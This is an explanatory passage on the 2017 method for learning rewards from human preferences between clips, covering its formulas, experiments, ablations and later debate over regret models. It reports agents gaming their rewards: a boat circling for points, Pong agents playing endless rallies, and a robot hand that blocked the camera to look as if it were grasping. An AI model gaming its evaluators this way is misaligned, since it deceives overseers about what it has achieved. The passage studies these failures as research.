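Later retellings have changed an important detail. DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to illustrate reward shaping, in which designers add rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn, and describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward. In the original account, those points were the game's own score, so the researchers' mistake was trusting a score that someone else had designed for human players, who would want to finish the race anyway.

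Amodei and Clark suggested three remedies. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or it could learn from many similar games that the goal is to finish. People could also evaluate its attempts, and "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have been enough to stop the circling. The last idea was plausible because anyone watching could see that the boat wasn't racing, but they reported no experiment testing it.

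### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers at Berkeley had meanwhile put the problem into mathematical form. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot share the human's reward function, but only the human knows it. The robot has to learn it as they act together, and the human has a reason to teach. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person performs the task as well as possible, which can be a poor way to teach. In one example, a person makes two items of stationery, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If paperclips are worth 0.49 to this person and staples 0.51, someone working alone would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot then infers that staples are much better and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one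 of each, which gives up 0.02, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

Christiano had no part in that paper, but he and his colleagues remark that their own set-up could be seen as an instance of this game in which the human can only state preferences. The resemblance is loose, because their algorithm did not calculate the best joint strategy. Doing so took too much computation for all but small problems, let alone Atari games, though Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later reduced that computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The people who compared clips for the 2017 paper also did not understand the algorithm, so they could hardly have planned their answers to teach it.

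### OpenAI and DeepMind

Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown did their work on the 2017 paper at OpenAI, and the other three authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, were at DeepMind. The published version lists Brown at Google Brain, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI. Introducing a podcast interview with Christiano, Filan (2021) says that Christiano finished his doctorate in 2017 and went on to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team.

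In DeepMind's announcement of 12 June 2017, Leike and colleagues presented the paper as the first result of a collaboration with OpenAI and directed readers to *Concrete Problems* for background. They wrote that getting a goal even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour, and that a person giving repeated feedback could spot and correct such behaviour during training. OpenAI announced the work a day later as a step towards safe AI, because the method removed the need for people to write goal functions. The two organisations planned to keep working together on long-term safety, and DeepMind researchers developed the idea into a wider research agenda in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).

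*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* gives safety less space than the announcements do. Two sentences of its introduction connect the difficulty of writing reward functions with fears about machines whose objectives differ from ours, citing *Concrete Problems* and works by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, but not Christiano's essays on approval. The paper then lists its requirements for a method: it should work when people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it, allow non-experts to teach, scale to large problems, and use little feedback. A robotics researcher with no interest in superintelligence could have wanted all of these. But the safety motive is well documented in Christiano's essays and *Concrete Problems*, which predate the experiments, so it was not invented afterwards for the announcements.

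Journalists emphasised the danger. Engadget (2017) began its July report with readers who feared a robot rebellion, and presented the two laboratories as joining forces to prevent one. In December, Fortune (2017) mentioned the joint work in an article about DeepMind's tests of whether agents stay safe as they learn. The earliest of these reports, The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), was more restrained. It was published on the day of OpenAI's announcement, and in it Amodei said that the results were limited to very simple environments. He suggested that people might convey more in less time by giving feedback in language, or by pointing to the parts of the screen that showed good behaviour. He also thought the method could be useful for tasks whose goals are hard to quantify, such as driving, organising events, writing and technical support.

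## How did the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues work?

Christiano and colleagues trained two neural networks at the same time: a policy, which controls the robot or plays the game, and a reward model, which gives each step of behaviour a number, r̂. The policy learns only from r̂, never from the game's score or the robot task's own reward, and the reward model learns r̂ only from people's choices between short clips. Akrour and colleagues had already used the same basic plan, and the way of asking questions came from Wilson and colleagues. Most of the new work was in making the plan succeed with deep networks, which learn from screen images and need millions of steps of practice.

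### Three processes at once

The system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts and produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total of the predicted rewards.
2. The system takes pairs of segments from recent trajectories and shows them as clips to a person, who picks the better one.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the choices collected so far.

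The three processes run at the same time, without waiting for one another. The first sends clips of the agent's behavior to the second, where a person chooses between them. Those choices go to the third, which updates the reward model and sends it back to the first. If the agent had to stop for every answer, it would be idle nearly all the time, because contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips.

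In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes rebuilding the system as a side project. According to his notes on the code, the agent's process adds a new clip to the queue only when the queue is empty. Otherwise it discards the clip, since clips take almost no effort to produce. The program never discards an answer, because answers take a person's time.

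### From a choice to a reward

To learn rewards from choices, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, with the sum of the predicted rewards in a clip as its score. If R(A) is that sum for clip A, then:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The sum has no discount rate, so a good event counts the same at the beginning of a clip as at the end. In effect, the method assumes that the person does not care when things happen within those one or two seconds.

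Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer the person chose:

loss = −Σ [μ(A) × log P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) × log P(B preferred to A)]

The sum covers the stored comparisons, and the two μ values record the person's answer. If the person chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. If the person called a tie, both are 0.5, which moves the two totals closer together because a tie is evidence that the clips are about equally good. If the person answered "can't tell", the system stores nothing, so the answer has no effect on the reward model.

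People also press the wrong key sometimes, even when one clip is obviously better. The Bradley-Terry formula makes such mistakes almost impossible when the totals are far apart. The team therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the probability to:

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

Suppose the reward model predicts a total reward of 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. The basic formula gives A a 0.731 chance of being picked, and the correction lowers this to 0.708. If the person picks A, the comparison adds −log 0.708, or 0.345, to the loss. If the person picks B, it adds −log 0.292, or 1.231. A tie adds the average of the two, 0.788.

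The correction makes little difference here, but it matters more when the model is confident. If A leads by 5 and the person picks B, the basic formula adds 5.01 to the loss and the corrected one adds 2.88. More importantly, the corrected loss pushes the two totals together only about a ninth as hard, because the answer was probably a mistake. Rahtz left the correction out because he couldn't at first see how to make it affect training. It does if the program mixes in the random answers before taking the logarithm.

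People choose between whole clips without marking which moment decided their choice. When a person prefers clip A to clip B, training raises the predicted reward of every step in A and lowers that of every step in B. If a step appears equally often in preferred and rejected clips, training both raises and lowers its predicted reward, which ends up near the middle. If people keep preferring clips in which the ball gets past the opponent, the steps that show this end up with high predicted rewards.

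### Training the reward model

For the Atari games, the reward model took four consecutive screen images of 84 by 84 pixels each, or 28,224 numbers. Christiano's team trained the whole reward model on the comparisons, whereas Deep TAMER used a separately trained network to compress its images. A network trained this way on only a few thousand comparisons can easily memorise the answers without learning what people like. The team made several choices to prevent or detect this.

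Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and averaged their predictions. Each model learned from its own random sample of the stored comparisons. The sample was as large as the database but allowed repeats, so it could include some comparisons more than once and leave others out. The program rescaled each model's output before averaging so that a model with larger numbers wouldn't outweigh the other two.

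The team also held out a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, to test each model on answers it hadn't trained on. To make memorising harder, they penalised large weights during training, a method called ℓ₂ regularisation. They adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on the held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. A higher ratio suggests that the model is memorising and needs a stronger penalty, while a ratio close to 1 suggests that the penalty is stopping it from learning. For Atari they added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

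Comparisons can't determine where zero lies, so the team shifted the rewards to an average of zero. They also gave the rewards a fixed spread, which they chose for Atari so that they could keep the settings that already worked with the real score.

Normalisation is easy to get wrong. Rahtz's training runs failed for a couple of months because he normalised the rewards and pixels incorrectly. The reward model predicted choices accurately throughout, so the usual check did not reveal the problem. He found it almost by accident, and the project took about eight months instead of the planned three.

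### Which clips to show, and when

For every pair of clips it showed a person, the system drew about ten candidate pairs from the agent's latest behaviour. Each of the three reward models predicted which clip the person would choose, and the system showed the pairs on which their predictions varied most. Suppose the models give the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being chosen. At least one of them must be badly wrong, so the models will learn something from the person's answer. The system would choose this pair over one for which all three models predict 50%, because those two clips may simply be equally good.

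The calculation takes much less computation than APRIL's, which estimated how much each answer would improve the final result. Christiano and colleagues called theirs a crude approximation and found that it worsened performance on some tasks. In early experiments, Rahtz also got better results with random pairs. He suggested that asking about the most uncertain clips might focus the questions on strange behaviour and neglect ordinary behaviour.

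The team asked many questions at the beginning and continued at a falling rate. The policy needs a reasonable reward model from the start, but it will later do things that no early clip showed. If people stop answering too soon, the agent may exploit the reward model's errors in these new situations. In Pong, it sometimes learned to keep a rally going forever. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from a policy that still acted randomly. The rate then fell in proportion to 2,000,000/(T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of frames so far, so it had halved after 2 million frames and fallen to a quarter after 6 million.

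For Atari, people first compared 500 pairs of clips from random play. The reward model trained on these comparisons 200 times over before the policy started to learn, because a policy trained on meaningless rewards might never recover. A full run used 5,500 comparisons, but the system kept only the latest 3,000. The reward model therefore gradually stopped training on the oldest ones and gave more weight to the agent's current play.

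| Setting | Atari games | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm for the policy | A2C | TRPO |
| Discount rate | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Clip length | 25 steps (1.7 seconds) | 15 to 60 steps (1.5 seconds) |
| Reward model's input | Four screen images | Observation and action |
| Reward model's hidden layers | Four image-processing layers, then one of 64 units | Two of 64 units |
| Comparisons from random behaviour | 500 | 25% of the total |
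| Later rate of questions, in proportion to | 5,000,000/(T + 5,000,000) | 2,000,000/(T + 2,000,000) |
| Spread (standard deviation) of the reward | 0.05 | 1 |

Clip length was also a compromise. People needed some time to understand even a short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in step with the clip's length. The team chose roughly the shortest clips for which this was true, because shorter ones would have wasted the effort people spent working out the scene.

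### Training the policy on a moving target

The predicted rewards change whenever new answers come in, so behaviour that once received a high reward may later receive a low one. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly and had already worked with changing rewards in research on imitation.

For Atari, Christiano and colleagues used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a deep-network relative of the method that trained the prosthetic arm. It ran 16 copies of the game in parallel and updated the policy after every five steps. For the robots, they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can change the policy. TRPO relies on this limit to keep the agent trying different actions, but a policy could still settle on a narrow set of actions before the reward model had learned what people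 wanted. The team therefore added a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. This was the only standard setting they had to change.

They also had to make sure that the agent learned the goal only from people. Atari games display the score, so a reward model could learn to read it from the screen. The team covered the score with a black patch in all seven games, and hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

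The end of an episode can also reveal the goal. If a simulation stops when the robot falls over, the agent can learn from this that falling matters. For the robots, the team replaced these endings with a penalty in the task's true reward, which the agent could learn about only through the comparisons. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or a game ended, so it experienced one continuous game. They also removed the penalty for using too much force at the joints from the robots' original reward, because a person watching a clip can't see force.

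Rahtz's rebuild gives some idea of which parts are essential. He used a single reward model, chose pairs at random, asked questions at a constant rate, and left out the ℓ₂ penalty and the correction for random answers. His agents still learned to move a dot to the centre of a square, to play Pong from synthetic feedback, and to drive level with other cars in Enduro from his own choices. The Enduro agent took about two and a half hours, including the hour he spent comparing the first 500 pairs. These are easy tasks, though, and he pointed out that his answers in Enduro covered nearly every position a car could take on the track. The reward model might have memorised those positions without learning anything more general.

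OpenAI later released its own version, RL-Teacher, which it describes in *Gathering human feedback*. RL-Teacher came with a web page for comparing clips and a reward model that programmers could attach to any agent.

### What the contractors saw

Contractors signed up for a time slot in a spreadsheet and opened a web page that played two clips side by side. They answered by clicking one of four buttons below the clips: "Left is better", "Right is better", "It's a tie" or "Can't tell". They could also use the arrow keys, which was faster. Christiano and colleagues note that the two clips almost never started from the same state. One might show a ship under heavy fire and the other a ship in empty space. Wilson's method had always restarted the simulator so that both clips began in the same state.

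The team told contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in each clip. Before working on an Atari game, contractors had to play it themselves for five minutes, because short clips make little sense to someone who doesn't know the game. They were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, how many lives it had, and what level it had reached. If the agent was already dead when a clip began, they were to count this as average play, but if they saw it die, they were to count the clip as definitely bad.

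Contractors also received guidance specific to each task. In Pong, knocking the ball past the opponent was good and letting it past the agent's own paddle was bad. In Qbert, changing the colour of the blocks was good, but jumping off the side was "very bad". For the one-legged Hopper robot, contractors looked first at how far its central joint moved to the right, and used its height to break a tie. For Ant, a four-legged robot, they looked first at whether it stood upright, then at its speed.

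In Reacher, a robot arm has to keep its tip near a red dot. Contractors had to prefer a clip in which the tip stayed at a middling distance over one in which it was close for a while and then far away. This rule determines how to add up distances over time. Suppose one arm spends half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2, while another stays at distance 1. Both have an average distance of 1, but their average squared distances are 2 and 1, so a reward that penalised squared distance would favour the second arm, as the rule requires.

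The instructions therefore contained much of what a programmer would have put into a reward function, including what to measure and which measure came first. The contractors could recognise these things in video, so nobody had to define them in terms of pixels or joint angles. But in the benchmark tasks they mostly applied a goal that the researchers had already put into words. For the backflip, which was closer to the intended use, the researchers compared the clips themselves.

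### Do people judge clips by summed reward?

The preference formula assumes that people choose between clips by adding up how good each moment was. What happened before a clip, or is about to happen after it, shouldn't matter. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who had developed TAMER, questioned this with several others. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far its actions fall short of the best ones available:

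regret(A) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the return from state s if the agent acts optimally from then on. Q*(s, a) is the return if it takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. Each term, V*(s) − Q*(s, a), is the return lost by taking a instead of the best action, so a clip in which every action is optimal has zero regret. The chance of choosing a clip follows the same S-shaped curve as before, except that it rises as regret falls rather than as summed reward increases.

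Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move and starts five moves from its destination, so the best route loses 5 points. In clip A, the van drives two moves towards the destination. In clip B, it drives two moves away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the 2017 formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. After clip A, the van has three moves left, for a total loss of 5 points and a regret of 0. After clip B, it has seven left, for a total loss of 9 points and a regret of 4. The regret formula gives clip A a 98% chance.

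The two models can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the car crashes. In the other clip, a car that was about to crash swerves and only scrapes the wall. The second car loses points for the scrape, and the first hasn't yet lost any for the coming crash, so the first clip has the higher summed reward. Most people would surely say the second driver did better.

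Knox and colleagues tested the two models with people recruited online. They taught the participants a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2, with small gains and losses for coins and roadblocks. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured how well each model predicted these preferences, using the same kind of loss as in training. The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model.

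The regret model improved on guessing by 0.12 and the summed-reward model by 0.07. On average, the regret model assigned a probability of about 57% to people's actual answers and the summed-reward model about 54%, so neither predicted individual choices well. When two clips were compared, people tended to prefer the one in which the van's prospects had improved more, even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward. This is more direct evidence for the regret model, because summed reward alone can't explain it.

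The choice of model also affected the learned rewards. With batches of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With batches of about 180 or more, both models always did. But Knox and colleagues had collected some of the preferences specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without them its policy did worse than moving at random.

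Knox and colleagues also argue that even if people did judge by summed reward, a researcher with unlimited answers couldn't tell which reward function is right. Adding 2 to the reward for every move would change no choice between clips of equal length, but the van would then gain 1 point per move instead of losing 1, so it would do best to drive around forever. Regret doesn't have this problem, because the change alters which actions are best. Christiano's team largely avoided the problem because they had removed the episode endings, so the agent couldn't gain or lose by finishing early. Knox and colleagues suspect that this weakness partly explains why researchers so often give all runs the same length.

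Preferences based on summed reward can also fail to show whether a gamble is worth taking. An even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10 is worth taking, but not if the prize is only 9. In both cases, a person who judged outcomes without error would prefer winning to abstaining and abstaining to losing, so the answers would be the same. A person who judged by regret would prefer the right decision even when it turned out badly.

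### Why the 2017 formula worked anyway

The 2017 method assumes that people judge by summed reward, so its success is puzzling if they judge by regret instead. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The method fits a number to each step so that the totals predict people's choices. If people judge by regret, that number is the step's optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), even though the programmer calls it a reward.

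In the van example, the optimal advantage is 0 for each move towards the destination and −2 for each move away. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards still drives straight to the destination. In general, the best action in every state has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative one, so the best policies remain the best. Learning may become easier, because the agent finds out immediately that a move was a mistake.

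The explanation holds exactly only if the learned advantages have no errors. If errors make the advantages around a loop of moves add up to slightly more than zero, an agent that gives full weight to future reward will prefer to repeat the loop forever. Knox and Stone had found such loops, called positive circuits, in TAMER's reward models. The 2023 paper argues that it would be simpler for the agent to follow the rule TAMER used, which is to take the action with the highest learned advantage and not look ahead.

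### Replies to the regret model

A person can judge regret only by knowing what the best action would have been, which Knox and colleagues acknowledged is less realistic when the person isn't an expert. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a person's false beliefs could mislead the learner. Suppose a robot is looking for treasure on a grid, and a person wrongly believes that if the robot leaves by the left edge, it will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. This person will prefer clips in which the robot heads left. A learner that models the grid correctly, and assumes the person does too, will conclude there is something valuable at the left edge.

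Marklund and Van Roy's alternative adds the person's own expectations to the summed reward:

score(A) = R(A) + V(last state of A)

V is what the person thinks will follow, correct or not. The learner fits R and V together, so the mistaken hope about the left edge goes into V and the wish for treasure goes into R. They prove that the recovered reward matches what the person wants under two assumptions. First, a reward function can express the person's preferences about the whole future. Second, the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the whole future they imagine starting with that clip. The method also recovers the right reward if people judge by summed reward alone.

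They also cite the 2017 experiments as a sign that people look ahead, because the learned rewards rose before points were scored. This is weak evidence, because Christiano and colleagues were describing runs with 1,400 synthetic answers, in which a program compared the clips' true total rewards without predicting what would come next. Rahtz also noticed that a reward model trained on synthetic feedback seemed to give a small reward for hitting the ball in Pong. Hitting the ball often comes just before a point, so a reward model can learn the connection from the clips.

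Two papers from 2026 continue the search for a better model. *SP3O* proposes one between summed reward and regret. It includes expected future reward, but requires people to understand only where the agent's current policy leads, not which policy is best. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* applies the regret view to language models that reason in several steps, and argues that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by where they expect it to lead.

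People's judgements may also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested in the delivery game whether they could move people towards either model. Showing people each clip's summed reward or regret made their choices fit the corresponding model significantly better, and so did teaching them to calculate it. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not in others. When people learned a model in one game and then judged clips from another, the training carried over for summed reward but not for regret, perhaps because regret is harder to calculate and the participants were tired.

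The 2017 team told its contractors to judge only the events in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there. That is close to an instruction to use summed reward, and it would favour the car that hadn't yet hit the wall. But the guidance for the double-pendulum task was inconsistent with this. The cart was supposed to try to swing fallen poles back up, so contractors had to give credit for an attempt before it succeeded. The contractors may have followed the formula more closely than the people in Knox's study, who had no such instructions, but the team didn't report testing its formula against any other account of how they chose.

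## What did the 2017 experiments show?

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and then on three behaviours that no existing score rewarded. Each robot task and game had a true reward, which the researchers hid from agents trained with the method but used to measure how well they had learned. Some of these agents learned from people's choices between clips, and others from synthetic feedback, in which a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents directly on the true reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, and hoped their method would do nearly as well.

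### Simulated robots

The robot tasks ran in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant had to travel to the right, and Reacher had to hold the tip of its arm near a dot. In the other two tasks, a cart had to keep one or two pendulums upright. The team included the single pendulum because it was about as hard as the tasks in earlier research.

People compared 700 pairs of clips for each task, which takes 35 to 58 minutes at three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although they learned less steadily and their results varied more. Human feedback was usually a little less effective than synthetic feedback, and 700 human comparisons were as effective as 350 to 700 synthetic ones, depending on the task.

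With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is surprising because the program that made the comparisons used only the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model gave positive rewards to any behaviour that usually came before a high reward, so the agent got useful feedback sooner. An anonymous reviewer for the conference found this explanation unsatisfying and wanted a more rigorous analysis. In the published version, Christiano and colleagues add that the difference might come from the scale of the rewards or from the bonus for varied actions. They had introduced that bonus for agents that learned from the reward model, so the two groups may have differed in more than their rewards. They reported no experiment that distinguishes between these explanations.

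On the Ant task, human feedback did significantly better than synthetic feedback. The team had told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal for learning to walk. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. This suggests that a hint can work better as an instruction to human judges than as a term in a reward formula. It doesn't show that the contractors noticed something a programmer would have missed, because the researchers had suggested the goal.

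The true reward in each of these tasks was a simple formula, with no terms more complicated than squares and products of quantities such as position and speed. Christiano and colleagues note that a much simpler reward model could have learned these formulas, but they wanted one that would also work for goals such as a backflip.

### Atari games

For each Atari game, contractors compared 5,500 pairs of clips while the agent trained for 50 million steps. The agents matched ordinary reinforcement learning less often than in the robot tasks. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives approximate scores for six of the seven games. The table shows the scores from synthetic feedback and the scores of the 2018 agent, which used DQN, a deep-network form of Q-learning. The last column gives the average score of an expert game tester.

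| Game | 2017 agent, 3,300 comparisons | 2017 agent, 5,500 comparisons | DQN agent, 6,800 comparisons | Expert tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 100 | 38 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 641 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | −8 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 5,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 74,374 |

On BeamRider and Pong, the 2017 agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with only 3,300 synthetic comparisons. On Seaquest and Qbert, they learned more slowly but eventually came close. They never matched it on Breakout or Space Invaders, although they often passed the first level of Space Invaders. Coming close to ordinary reinforcement learning didn't always mean playing well. On Seaquest, the agent did so with about 1,200 points, while the tester averaged more than 74,000.

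On most games, human feedback did as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic comparisons. Often, 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: people made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run inconsistently, and contractors worked at uneven rates, so too many of their answers concerned a narrow part of the game. In a similar set-up a year later, Ibarz and colleagues found that people gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time. The 2017 team had assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time, which implies about 5% wrong answers, since half of random answers are right by chance.

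With human feedback, the agent never learned to beat the first level of Qbert. The team thought that short clips of the game might be confusing and hard to judge. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout. The paper does report substantial improvement on Breakout, with scores of up to 50, but those results came from synthetic feedback.

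Enduro, a car-racing game, gave the opposite result. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so ordinary reinforcement learning with A2C made little progress, as did training on synthetic comparisons. Human contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent made any progress towards overtaking. Their instructions only told them to favour passing cars and not being passed, so they seem to have introduced this credit for partial progress themselves. The agent they trained did better than the one trained on the game's score, and Leike and colleagues called its results superhuman.

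However, A2C was a weak baseline in Enduro. Christiano and colleagues say that the human-trained agent did about as well as DQN trained on the game's score. The DQN agent in the table also learned to play well from synthetic comparisons alone. The partial credit people gave therefore made up for A2C's difficulty in exploring this game, which a different learning algorithm could overcome without that help.

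Another reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one, and suspected that people judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next. The 2017 paper reports how well the agents played but doesn't measure this match. OpenAI released videos in which a bar beside the game showed the reward model's prediction of how much a person would approve. According to OpenAI, the videos indicate that agents learned to value oxygen in Seaquest, to anticipate rewards in Breakout and Pong, and to recover from crashes in Enduro. These are selected examples, but they are consistent with the reward model giving credit before the agent scored points.

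### Behaviours without a score

The researchers used the same settings to teach three behaviours that the benchmarks didn't reward. Hopper learned a backflip from 900 comparisons, and Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800. Each took less than an hour. In Enduro, the agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them, after about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. It stayed almost exactly level for a substantial part of the game, but changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. When Rahtz rebuilt the experiment, he avoided the problem by adding a time limit that ended the game before the weather changed.

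These behaviours are the best evidence for the method's intended use, because nobody had supplied a reward function for them. But the researchers judged the clips themselves, so the experiments don't show that people without technical training could have taught the same things. There was also no score to measure success, so readers had to rely on descriptions and videos. In the notes to its released code, *rl-teacher*, OpenAI also describes a Walker robot that dances like a ballerina and a Cheetah that tap-dances. It says that all the videos are "cherry-picked", so they show what the method can produce but not how often it succeeds.

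### Removing parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method to see which mattered. They used synthetic feedback for these tests, with 700 comparisons for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game.

In one test, the program reported each clip's true total reward, and the reward model learned to predict that number instead of a choice between clips. A number contains more information than a comparison, but comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. The researchers attributed this to the rewards varying widely in size, which made the numbers hard to predict. In the Atari games, they had limited all rewards to between −1 and 1, which largely removed this problem, and neither kind of feedback was consistently better. The team had chosen comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than scores. The robot results give another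 reason to use comparisons, since a reward model may learn from them more easily.

Comparing clips of the robots' behaviour also worked much better than comparing single steps. The team estimated that getting the same results with single steps would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame.

Choosing questions by disagreement among the three reward models made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues also found that this method did no better than choosing at random, and they stopped using three models because it slowed training.

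The most harmful change was to collect all the comparisons at the beginning, which made the feedback offline. The reward model was trained only on comparisons of an untrained agent's behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player seldom wins a point, so the early clips probably showed much more about losing points than about winning them. Leike and colleagues add that a reward model may overestimate the reward in unfamiliar situations, which encourages the agent to seek them out. With online feedback, a person would soon see the endless rallies and could prefer clips in which the agent scored. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to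 give feedback throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues later saw similar failures in three other games when they trained new agents on a fixed reward model.

### The robot hand

Continued feedback doesn't help if the people giving it are mistaken. OpenAI's announcement describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The people judging it saw the scene from only one camera, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The team fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

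In Pong, the reward model mispredicted what people would prefer, and more comparisons could have corrected it. With the hand, the reward model could predict people's choices perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour, so more comparisons from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the mistake. The team could fix it because somebody noticed the problem and knew which information the judges lacked. OpenAI gave no figures on how often the hand did this or how well it grasped objects afterwards, and the example is not in the paper.

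### What the feedback cost

A full Atari run used 5,500 pairs of clips, and each clip lasted 25 steps. The share of the agent's behaviour that people saw was therefore:

5,500 × 2 × 25 / 50,000,000 = 275,000 / 50,000,000 = 0.55%

At 15 steps per second, the Atari clips add up to about 5 hours of play out of 926. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes, or about 1.1% of the 70 hours the robot practised. Christiano and colleagues write that they reduced the need for human interaction by roughly a factor of 1,000, and DeepMind's figure of 0.1% implies the same. The Atari figures give a factor of about 180, which is still a large saving.

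Each Atari training run took about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card. The machine cost about $700 a month, so the computing for each run cost about $25. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons took five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues but used less than ten times as much human time, because their judges watched short clips instead of whole attempts at a task.

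Since labour and computing cost about the same, Christiano and colleagues argued that there was already little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further. The conference version leaves this argument out, and Leike and colleagues disagreed with it in DeepMind's announcement. They wrote that people had to review several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, and that this number would have to fall before the method could be used on real-world problems. The cost comparison also covers only one successful run, with judges on the minimum wage. If a task required a doctor's judgment, the labour would cost many times more than the computing.

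### Single runs and later versions

The team ran each experiment with human feedback only once, but averaged their other results over five runs for the robots and three for most of the games. This matters because deep reinforcement learning can give very different results between runs with the same settings. Rahtz discovered this near the end of his project, when he returned to his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square. He ran three copies of a job that had worked before, and only one succeeded. Some of the differences between human and synthetic feedback in the 2017 results, including those on Ant and Enduro, may therefore be due to chance. The team also reported that progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor hadn't kept to the usual schedule.

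One author judged the clips for Reacher and Cheetah because the team was short of time. Contractors judged the clips for the other six robot tasks and the seven games. Their instructions came close to stating the true reward, so the benchmark results mainly show that people can convey a known goal through comparisons. The results are weaker evidence that the method can capture a goal that nobody has managed to put into words.

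A third reviewer called the method a trivial extension of earlier work, "without any major difficulties", but Rahtz's experience suggests it was harder to get working than this implies. Getting his program to succeed in one supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing its first version. He spent about $850 on computing, partly because he had to repeat so many runs. When he corrected a mistake in how he had applied dropout to the reward model, the agent stopped learning, although the reward model predicted choices as accurately as before.

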